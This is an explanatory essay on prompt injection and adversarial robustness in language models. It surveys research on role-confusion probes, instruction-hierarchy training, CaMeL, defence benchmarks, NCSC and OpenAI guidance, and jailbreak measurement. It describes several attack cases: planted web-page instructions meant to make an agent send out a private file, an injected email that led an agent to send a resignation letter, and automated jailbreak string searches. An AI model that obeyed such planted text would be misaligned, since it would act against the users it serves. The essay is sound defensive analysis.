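At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from those numbers, in this case the role of the text. Ordinary conversations are poor training material for this probe because the label and the style nearly always go together. Text labelled "user" tends to sound like a question or a request, so the probe might learn to recognise requests rather than labels.

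Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking passages of ordinary web text and placing each one under five labels: system, user, tool, assistant, and the separate label that reasoning models use for their intermediate steps. The words were identical each time, so the probe could tell the versions apart only by what the label did to the hidden states. For a token with hidden state h, the trained probe gives

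P(role | h)

for each of the five roles, and the five probabilities add up to 1.

The researchers then ran the probe in gpt-oss-20b on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. They changed only the labels.

| Labels on the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning text is reasoning (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85 |
| No labels | 83 |
| Everything labelled "user" | 85 |

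With the correct labels, the user's messages averaged 3 per cent on this measure and the model's answers 5 per cent, so the probe worked well on conversation even though it had not been trained on any. Removing the labels made almost no difference. When all the text was labelled as the user's, the reasoning text still averaged only 2 per cent as user text.

Those figures come from one conversation in one model. A wider test, on 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, more closely resembled a prompt injection. The researchers put users' messages under the "tool" label, where an agent would find a planted command. The probes still gave the messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's, and at most a 20 per cent probability of being a tool result. The label did have some effect, since in one model the probability of being the user's had been 99.7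 per cent with the correct label.

To connect this with behaviour, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a planted instruction to send a private file elsewhere. The instruction stayed the same while the text around it varied across 212 versions, some of which claimed that the user was speaking. They measured how strongly the instruction registered as the user's and grouped 1,000 trials by that score. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70 per cent in the highest. Even among the versions that claimed to come from the user, the attack succeeded more often when the score was higher.

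The probes gave a similar result for system prompts. The later a token appeared in the text, the less strongly the probes identified it as part of the system prompt, and adding system labels did not change this. This may explain developers' observation that the later parts of long system prompts have less influence.

### Cause or correlation

Ye and colleagues call role confusion the cause of prompt injection. Before the model starts writing, their probe's score predicts whether an injection will succeed, but that doesn't establish that role confusion is the cause. Wording that makes a command sound like the user's might raise the score and separately make the model more likely to obey.

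Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe one such route. A model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, when it predicts the next token, and injected text can draw attention away from the system prompt. A command that reads like a user's request could do this and also be mistaken for one. Keeping the command's wording fixed doesn't rule this out, because the surrounding words differ.

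The paper's separate diagnostic attack also became far less successful when the researchers changed its style but kept its meaning. This is good evidence that style matters, but it doesn't show what a change in style does inside the model. A more direct test would leave the text unchanged and shift the hidden states towards "tool". If the agent then stopped obeying the text, there would be much stronger evidence that the hidden states cause the obedience.

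The probes also show only what a simple classifier can find. A model could encode the true label in another part of the hidden state and fail to use it. The result without labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe has to divide its probability among five roles and can't answer "none". That problem doesn't affect the test where everything has the user's label, since the probe could then give a correct answer. So the paper's claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" goes further than its evidence. The experiments support the weaker claim that style strongly affects an internal signal that labels also affect, and that this signal correlates with obedience.

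Ye and colleagues also think that today's models resist injections mostly because they have memorized what attacks look like. This matters for any repair because a model that has learned to treat upload requests as suspicious will do the same when its owner asks for an upload, whereas a model that could identify who was speaking could obey her and ignore the same request in an email. Their evidence is indirect. Models do very well on known attacks and much worse on new ones, which memorization would explain, but an imperfect ability to distinguish roles might also explain it.

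### The argument that training cannot guarantee a cure

Many researchers doubt that training can ever remove the weakness. Their reasons fit together as an argument with four premises:

1. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
2. The role labels in that sequence have only the force that training gives them.
3. An attacker who writes some of the data can imitate the style of any role.
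4. A distinction that a model has learned from examples fails on some inputs.

So training alone cannot guarantee that a model will never obey text without authority.

Training may still make attacks rare, though the argument gives no estimate of how rare. The argument also does not rule out a guarantee from something other than training. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Separate channels and separate encodings

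Engineers have solved a similar problem before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the exchange. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new system stopped this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Sending commands and data to a database separately protects against SQL injection in the same way.

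The nearest equivalent for a language model is to mark every token with its source. A model begins by converting each token t into a list of numbers E(t). Tong Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that it should also learn a list R(s) for each source s and add the two, so that the model starts from

x = E(t) + R(s).

Ordinary control tokens mark only where a message begins and ends, but here every word of a supplier's email has the mark for "tool". The supplier chooses the words, t, but not the mark, s. This answers much of the premise that the model receives everything as a single sequence. It also means that an attacker can imitate the user's style but not the user's mark.

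But the later layers receive the sum and learn from examples how much weight to give the part that came from R(s), so the mark doesn't determine what the model does with the email. A telephone exchange could ignore callers' voices because it never needed to understand them, but the assistant can't ignore the email because the owner wants to know its contents. The answer should change if the supplier writes that the cables will arrive in June, but not if he writes that the assistant should tell the owner June, and the model can distinguish these sentences only by their meaning.

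David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a related point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He writes that a database can enforce a real difference between instructions and data, while a language model only predicts the next token. On his account, methods that mark data or train models to rank instructions impose that difference on a technology that lacks it. These methods can still lower the failure rate. Role probes could test whether separate encodings do more than lower the failure rate, since a model that used them well should represent a user-style command in an email as a tool result.

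### Training on the hierarchy

If labels have only the force that training gives them, developers can train models to give those labels more weight. OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. To teach the model to follow compatible lower-ranked instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to write the same poem. To teach it to ignore conflicting lower-ranked instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing them.

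Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 per cent even though the training included none, so the model had learned more than how to resist the specific attacks it was trained on. The model also refused some harmless requests. The researchers assumed that it should ignore every instruction it found in web pages, a rule that would not suit a programmer who wants an agent to follow a README file.

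Later methods change the training examples or the way a model learns from them. SecAlign teaches a model to reject injected commands through preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to favour the better one. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes an easy way to make such pairs. It takes two instructions for changing a piece of text, such as putting it in capitals and reversing its word order, and runs a small program for each. Each reply correctly follows one of the instructions, and the ranking of the instructions decides which reply is better. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five ranks and gives severe violations more weight.

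The most thorough published test is by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. They state the hierarchy in terms of sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

Each role in turn narrows the set of responses the model can choose from, and the model ignores any role whose instructions would leave none. Under this formula, the supplier's request to recommend his saddles would pass, although OpenAI's published rules give it no authority. A model could therefore follow the formula perfectly and still include advertising in its responses.

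The training tasks were deliberately simple, such as always including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and a program could check every reply. For each task, an attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the model in training and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training was then rewarded if it followed the higher-ranked instruction. This is a form of adversarial training that uses text instead of images with altered pixels.

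Across 16 tests, GPT-5-Mini followed the hierarchy 84.1 per cent of the time before this training and 94.1 per cent after it. Its score on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44 per cent to 100 per cent. It also improved against attacks that impersonate a system message, which is relevant to the premise about imitation. It improved in conversations that have little in common with guarding a PIN too, which suggests it had not only memorised attacks.

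Adaptive attacks have overturned many results that earlier papers reported for such defences. Guo and colleagues therefore hired 127 people to attack the models and let them revise each attempt. They usually offered a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded.

| Model | Tasks with a successful attack (%) | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2 | 33 |
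| After the training | 11.7 | 52 |
| After the training, with a monitor | 7.1 | 43 |

The monitor was a copy of the trained model that checked each reply for violations. Training cut successful attacks by about two thirds, even though people tried harder. But in more than one task in ten, someone with an ordinary education still succeeded after about fifty tries.

The researchers also trained another model to attack the finished one, with the finished model's weights fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training, but more slowly when the monitor was in place. A developer can retrain a model against the attacks found this way, but a released model doesn't change until its next update, which gives outside attackers time to look for attacks that work.

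The training had modest drawbacks. The model's win rate against OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a score for how well users would like its style fell from 46 to 40, but its results in science and mathematics did not get worse. The balance between robustness and helpfulness depended on training with harmless requests that only looked forbidden. Without them, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3 to 61.3.

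Ye and colleagues expect a similar drawback with imitation. A model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning, without knowing where the text came from, must also distrust some of its real reasoning. Separate encodings might avoid this by giving the model a better sign of a text's source than its style. On the present evidence, training makes attacks by imitation harder but doesn't prevent them.

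### Whether a low failure rate is enough

Nobody has proved that every learned distinction must fail on some input. The premise rests on experience and on the fact that developers cannot test every possible text. The untested texts alone are enough to prevent a guarantee, because developers could not tell a perfect model from one whose weak points nobody had found.

The best reply grants all this and asks why anyone needs a guarantee. Clerks fall for forged invoices, and firms still employ clerks. OpenAI takes roughly this view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), where it compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and sets out to make attacks harder and more expensive. A rough estimate of the remaining risk is

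expected loss = N × p × L,

where N is the number of attacks that reach the assistant, p the chance that each one succeeds, and L the loss from a success. Suppose that 200 planted emails a year reach the workshop's assistant and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of working. If a success means a wrong delivery date that costs £150, the expected loss is £30 a year, and the owner can reasonably live with it. If a success means a false order for £20,000 of parts, the expected loss is £4,000.

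The formula also makes the chance p look more stable than it is. A text that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others, as repeated attacks in the 2026 competition did, whereas a clerk may still suspect a forgery that deceived a colleague. An average measured on last month's attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of next month's.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only the developer can repair a model, so the comparison shifts responsibility to users or at least suggests that such failures are acceptable. The article finds it hard to justify agents for banking or confidential documents on these terms. The objection is strongest where L is large. A low failure rate seems sufficient for delivery dates. For payments, a developer would do better to reduce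 L, which doesn't require the model to recognise an attack.

### Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its permissions tricks it into using them. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because developers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program but can't be sure of fixing it in a model. He advises them to constrain the system's actions with ordinary software. One simple rule, which he takes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant that has opened a supplier's email could then do no more than the supplier could. This would keep the three conditions for theft from all being met at once.

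CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is more selective. It separates planning a job from reading the documents. Suppose the owner asks her assistant to tell Priya, her mechanic, the delivery date in the supplier's latest confirmation.

A planning model receives the owner's request and a list of the available tools. It sees no documents. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, a programming language, which might look like this:

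```
file = latest_confirmation("supplier")
date = find(file, "delivery date")
send_message("Priya", date)
```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan line by line. It fetches the confirmation and stores it under the name "file" without showing it to the planning model. To find the date, it passes the file to another model, which can read it and return an answer but can't use tools. The interpreter stores the answer, "12 March 2027", with a record that it came from the supplier's document. It then checks whether the rules allow information from that source to go to Priya and, because they do, sends her the date.

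Suppose the confirmation also contains a hidden request to send the supplier a list of his competitors' prices. The reading model may treat the request as an instruction, but it has no email tool, and the plan, which was finished before anyone opened the file, has no step that looks up prices or writes to the supplier. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this design with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which services a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can use it to send out private data, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call and takes into account where the data came from.

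CaMeL does not protect the value itself. If the white line contains the date 30 June, the reading model may return that date, and the interpreter will follow the plan and send Priya the wrong date. The strength of the protection also depends on the software around the models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that several features of Python make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow. Someone also has to write the rules, and if a rule is too permissive, an attacker can exploit it without fooling any model.

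An agent with this protection completes fewer of the jobs whose steps depend on what the documents say. If the owner asks her assistant to do whatever the confirmation requires before delivery, the planning model can't write a useful plan, because it isn't allowed to see the requirements, which might include measuring a doorway or paying a deposit. Wang and colleagues place CaMeL among the defences that support only tasks with steps fixed in advance. The loss would be small for an office assistant that mostly looks things up, but large for a coding agent that has to follow project files and react to error messages.

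### Defences that ignore what the task needs

This drawback is easy to miss because many tests don't include such tasks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences against prompt injection and judged that 34 of the defences could not handle tasks in which the agent has to decide its next action from something it reads. They also examined five existing tests, including the commonly used AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 attacks, and found that none had tasks designed for this. If the user's request determines every step, a defence can block the attacks by having the agent ignore most of what it reads, and the agent can still finish the task.

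They built a test called AgentPI to fill the gap. Its tasks require the agent to use what it reads to choose a tool, fill in a value, decide between two actions, make a calculation, or follow instructions the user has told it to follow. In the workshop, such a task would be to check the delivery date and write to the customer only if it falls after 15 March. The attacks target the same decisions, for example by planting a false date, so they don't always include a request for a forbidden action.

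Wang and colleagues then tried eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, stopped almost all attacks that switched the agent to another tool. But with Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30 per cent of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. It also took only 79 per cent as long as the unprotected agent, because it often stopped early. Judged only on attack success rates and running times, Progent would have looked like the best of the eight.

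Defences that only changed the prompt left the agent about as useful as before but gave little protection. Task Shield, which uses an additional model to check whether each action serves the user's request, made the agent take about three times as long. None of the eight defences dealt well with attacks that corrupted a value or a decision. For example, the agent is allowed to message a customer whether or not the message is based on a correct date, so checking the action does not reveal the error.

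GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, and CaMeL was not among the eight, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But the flaw in the older tests doesn't depend on the model, and other researchers have also addressed it. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces a test whose requests deliberately leave out details that the agent has to find in its context. *ATrust* (2026) compares CaMeL with several other defences and counts completed tasks both with and without an attack, so a defence that stops attacks by refusing everything scores zero on both counts.

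### The positions of OpenAI and the UK's cyber security agency

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’", and David C of the NCSC wrote that there is a good chance nobody will ever stop it as thoroughly as SQL injection. They disagree more about what to do next.

OpenAI puts much of its effort into finding attacks before outsiders do. For the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, it trained a model to write injections, try them on a simulated copy of the agent and revise them. The attacker model can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. In one case, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks it finds and uses them to improve monitoring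 and other safeguards. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks, and read its requests for confirmation carefully.

In 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI suggested going further by training the attacker and defender at the same time. They expect this to work only if a program can check the results, because otherwise both models might drift from the real goal. Many of an assistant's decisions, such as whether a note in an email is information or an order, are hard for a program to check.

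The NCSC's David C starts by considering what a successful attack could do. He advises against using a language model at all where the remaining risk to a system's security is unacceptable. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword a command in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose makers promise to "stop" prompt injection. He fears that prompt injection will follow the course of SQL injection, which became widespread because few websites had taken precautions by the time they depended on databases.

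The agency's advice became more specific in 2026. In May it co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance says organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions, the NCSC published its own interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. For higher-risk uses, it recommended sandboxes, network connections that stay closed unless a task needs them, and a person who can step in. Formal guidance is to replace this advice later.

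Under the May guidance, the workshop's assistant could look up delivery dates but should not have free use of a mailbox that contains every supplier's prices. OpenAI and its competitors are trying to make that kind of access safe enough to sell.

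## Are misleading prompts adversarial examples?

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, and progress has been slow. Developers of language models should expect similarly slow progress if misleading prompts are the same problem in text. If the problem is different, some of the methods developed for image classifiers will not apply, but there may also be less reason for pessimism.

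### Four premises

The argument for treating them as the same problem has four premises:

1. Someone chose the input to cause an error.
2. The right behaviour is the same with the change as without it.
3. The error exploits something the model learned in training.
4. The same input often works on other models.

An altered photograph of a dog that a network labels "ostrich" fits all four, but the misleading texts from the bicycle workshop fit some better than others.

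| Input | Chosen to cause error | Right behaviour unchanged | Exploits training | Works on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | Sometimes | Yes | Probably | Sometimes |
| Ambiguous question | Rarely | No | Probably | Yes, but it is ambiguous to every reader |
| Impossible demand | Rarely | No | Probably | Yes, but no model could meet it |
| Hidden instruction | Usually | Yes, if its author has no authority | Probably | Often |

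Each kind of misleading input can be accidental or deliberate. The supplier did not intend the sentence about his warehouse to mislead, whereas the researchers who added a fact about cats to maths problems had searched for sentences that caused mistakes.

They are much easier to tell apart by whether the right behaviour stays the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) designed two of the tests in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* so that it does. In one, the model has to say whether the first word of a prompt is longer than the second, and the attacker can only add text at the end, so the answer can't change. The warehouse sentence also leaves the right answer unchanged, since the cables still arrive on 12 March.

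Changing the delivery line to "12/03/2027" changes what the assistant should do. If it still answers "12 March" without mentioning the ambiguity, it has missed a change that matters. A network fooled by an altered photograph makes the opposite mistake, because it reacts to a change that should not affect its answer. When the owner wants a 60-word clause quoted in a 50-word reply, there is no right answer to preserve. One tester could count it as an error if the assistant doesn't mention the conflict, but another might accept a sensible guess.

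A hidden instruction does not change the delivery date, so 12 March is still the right answer. But that depends on who wrote the instruction. The image problem has no equivalent, because pixels have no author whose wishes might count.

The premise about training is too easy to satisfy, since almost any error by a trained model reflects something it learned or failed to learn. It is most informative when a prompt contains irrelevant sentences. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) read models' written reasoning and found that the models tried to use every piece of information in a prompt. This works in most exercises, where the numbers given are relevant. It resembles image classifiers' reliance on non-robust features, which also helps on ordinary data but causes errors under attack. However, a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence than the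 experiment with relabelled photographs.

Hidden instructions that work on one model often work on others, as many of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 did in the 2026 prompt-injection competition. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites this transfer as one reason fixed defences against adversarial prompts fail. Ambiguous questions also confuse many models, but the ambiguity is in the question, so nobody has to find a weakness in one model and transfer it to another.

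An irrelevant sentence that someone chose to cause errors is an adversarial example in nearly the original sense. A hidden instruction also counts as one once rules about whose instructions the model should follow determine what it should do. The term is mostly unhelpful for ambiguous and impossible requests, because methods for preserving the right answer don't help when there is no single right answer.

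### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Even where the comparison holds, adversarial machine learning (ML) may be a harder problem for large language models (LLMs) than for image classifiers. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier broken many defences for image classifiers.

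Researchers studying adversarial images shared a limit on how much an attacker could change an image. Robustness within that limit was never enough for real security, but a network that failed within it was clearly not robust. The shared limit also let researchers compare defences. Jailbreaks have no natural limit. A ban on instructions for making explosives applies whatever the user types, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. But some successful attacks are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied, and researchers have no agreed standard for separating these from real discoveries.

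Finding the worst case is also harder, because nobody can write "harmful reply" as a formula. Automated attacks on language models therefore aim for a substitute, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to the request. Rando and colleagues report, on evidence from 2024, that people writing attacks by hand find worse cases than automated searches do. This matters for defence because adversarial training needs a program that keeps producing strong attacks. However, OpenAI has since trained models that write and revise prompt injections.

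An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but judging an attack on a language model means deciding whether the reply is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and attackers may be able to fool the judge too. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the same harmful replies as the judge. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an attack a month later may not know which version she is testing.

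These difficulties make progress hard to prove, but the claim in the subtitle is stronger. The models could be getting safer even if no one can measure it well.

### Replies to the pessimists

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, which means recognizing guacamole and never mistaking a cat for it, while a chat model only has to avoid certain replies, whatever the user asks. A developer could check each finished reply for dangerous information without having to understand the prompt, since a reply without that information is of no use to the attacker.

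They answer that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, and that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways. The view is still fairly strong for narrowly defined material. It doesn't help much with prompt injection, where the same output can be right on one occasion and wrong on another. A delivery date of 30 June, for example, could be wrong for one order but correct for another.

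Another view is that the field has at last moved from a toy problem to a real one. Researchers could have set artificial limits for text as well, such as attacks of a fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers who can write anything. On this view, slow progress is acceptable because researchers are working on what matters. Rando and colleagues see value in exposing real weaknesses, but they think scientific understanding requires small, exactly defined problems, and that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving larger ones.

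Developers can also make failures rarer by surrounding a model with filters and keeping the details private. This has clearly protected users, but it prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. Rando and colleagues do not deny that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they argue that a better average is weak evidence about the worst case. In the 2026 competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt but still failed at least once in about a third of the scenarios.

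### What a guarantee for text covers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a defence's results can depend heavily on how much of the system the attacker can use. One small model with a filter against improbable-looking text refused 98 per cent of harmful requests when the attacker had prepared against the unprotected model. It refused none when the attacker could work on the model and filter together. Three other fixed defences did about as badly. The attack was automated, so human attackers may have no advantage over a program with full access.

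Defences that randomly alter the input did better, with 62 to 88 per cent of requests refused, but the randomness may only have made attacks harder to find. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated limit can alter a decision. Their certificates apply to a safety detector, a model that scores how harmful a request looks.

Suppose the system makes many copies of a request, hides each token in each copy with probability β, and averages the detector's scores to get p. An attacker then changes d tokens. In a share βᵈ of the copies, chance hides all d of them, and those copies look exactly as they would have without the attack. Even if the detector misses the harm in every other copy, the average can't fall below

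p − (1 − βᵈ).

If this is above the threshold for raising the alarm, no change of d tokens can switch the alarm off.

With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, βᵈ is 0.01, so there is no useful guarantee unless p is above 0.99. With five changed tokens, even a perfect score of 1 guarantees an average of only 0.00001. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the alarm sounds if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. They chose this value using ordinary requests but did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of their setups, the average guarantee fell to zero tokens.

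The version with GPT-4o as the detector replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, and its guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens on 50 harmful requests. In a setting meant for text added after a request, the guarantee for a Llama 3 detector covered 6.41 tokens, but only for substitutions within a region of fixed size. Neither guarantee covers the model's reply, which is much harder to certify.

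A guarantee covering more than two tokens isn't always desirable, because changing a few words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the detector should not flag. The researchers estimated that the harmful meaning of their requests was sure to survive only 2.12 token changes on average. For longer texts, the guarantee falls well short of this estimate. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60 tokens, but the best guarantee rose to only 6.84.

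### Counting the attacker's computation

Security engineers rarely ask for a proof that nobody can break a system. They estimate its work factor, which is the computing effort an attacker would need. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to jailbreaks. If one model gives in at once and another on the tenth attempt, a test that allows ten attempts counts both as complete failures. They add up the arithmetic operations instead. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about

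2 × N × L

operations. Their main measure is the average number spent per request by the time half of the attacks have succeeded.

Two attacks were tested on three sizes of Qwen2.5. One uses the model's weights to search for an effective string of tokens, and the other tries ready-made wordings.

| Parameters | String search: trillions of operations | String search: success after ten steps (%) | Ready-made wordings: trillions of operations | Ready-made wordings: success after ten steps (%) |
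|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99 | 8.2 | 99 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81 | 13.4 | 98 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73 | 22.8 | 94 |

The computation needed for the string search rose 20-fold, and that for the ready-made wordings rose 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects mainly against attacks that need a lot of computation. The success rates support this, but the two ratios exaggerate it. Each step of the search runs the target model more than a hundred times, so attacking a model 14 times as large takes almost 14 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to fool. An attempt with a ready-made wording runs the target once, along with a judge model whose size never changes, so the total computation rises less as the target gets larger.

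Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to fool with ready-made wordings, but it raised the success rate of the string search from 36 to 67 per cent. Attacks on the safety-trained version took about five times as much effort for some kinds of harm as for others.

All these attacks take little effort in absolute terms. A string search took one to three minutes on a single graphics card per request. The models were small and none of the attacks targeted a particular defence, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. An attacker may also be able to reuse a successful text. In one test, strings found on one model worked on another 15 per cent of the time, although the paper names two different models as their source. If finding a text takes effort C and the text works on k victims, the effort per victim is C/k, so a high work factor protects people much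 less when the same text works on many of them.

### Larger models

Making a model larger does not reliably protect it from attack. Howe and colleagues attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, most of which they had trained to sort text into two classes. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

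With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, though more computation. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size tested, but by less against larger models. If that trend continued, very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. But the models tested were far smaller than today's best, and in the 2026 competition, general ability was only weakly related to resistance.

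### Longer reasoning

A developer can also have a reasoning model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a block of text that an attacker had written to make it answer "42". For an attacker of any given strength, longer reasoning eventually brought the success rate towards zero, although nobody had trained the models against these attacks. It also helped against instructions planted in web pages. When 40 people tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview, they needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

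Longer reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could reword requests for harmful information. The attacker soon found versions that a model could answer without clearly breaking a rule, and even human graders often disagree about whether such answers break one. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule it knows but can't make up for a rule that is vague or missing.

Tests on open models gave similar results. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. However, the reasoning itself became less safe. In one model, the share of reasoning traces free of injected content fell from about 90 to below 20 per cent. That may not matter if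 the final answer is right and nobody else sees the reasoning, but it does matter if the reasoning contains a password or the model calls tools while reasoning.

More effort does help with harmful requests when they are hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which the harmful aim was spread over a long text. In one comparison, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0 per cent with low effort to 80.4 per cent with high effort.

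Altered images are harder to defend against. One set fooled an image-reading version of o1 46 per cent of the time, and 39 per cent of the time with the most reasoning tested. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that reasoning helps only if the model's training already lets it make some sense of the attacked input. They trained the image-reading part of a model against attacks, and extra reasoning then improved its robustness much more than it did for the original model. Given an altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned the snout four times, decided there wasn't one and answered incorrectly.

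Longer reasoning can also make models more easily distracted. Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and inserted up to five irrelevant statements in the middle. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. When the researchers used five irrelevant statements and sorted DeepSeek R1's answers to each question by length, its accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent as the answers got longer.

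R1's result doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more. When the researchers asked R1 for different amounts of reasoning, its accuracy did not fall in the same way. Opus 4 got worse in both tests, which is better evidence that length causes errors. Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, also sorted answers by length. When distractors were present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy for every benchmark and model in that analysis.

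The two sets of results probably differ because only the arithmetic and QwQ-32B tests included instructions about what to ignore. With those instructions, longer reasoning gave the models more chances to notice that they were breaking a rule. The fruit test didn't identify the extra statements as irrelevant, so longer reasoning gave the models more chances to find a use for them. This explanation could be tested directly by adding such an instruction to the fruit questions and checking whether longer reasoning then helped.

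A higher reasoning setting can help on average, even though an unusually long chain of reasoning at a given setting is a bad sign. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. For the workshop's assistant, a rule against obeying documents and more time to apply it should help with the white line about 30 June, but neither would necessarily help with the sentence about the warehouse. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily distracted.

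### The comparison with people

People make many of the same mistakes as language models, so it would be unfair to call a model defective for every such error. If you ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people will say two, although the ark was Noah's. Clerks also follow forged letters that appear to come from their managers.

Researchers call an altered photograph an adversarial example because it fools a model while people still see what it shows. If it fooled people too, it would be closer to an optical illusion. By that standard, the fruit questions are good candidates because a child could answer them, but an ambiguous date is a poor one because even a careful person might guess wrong.

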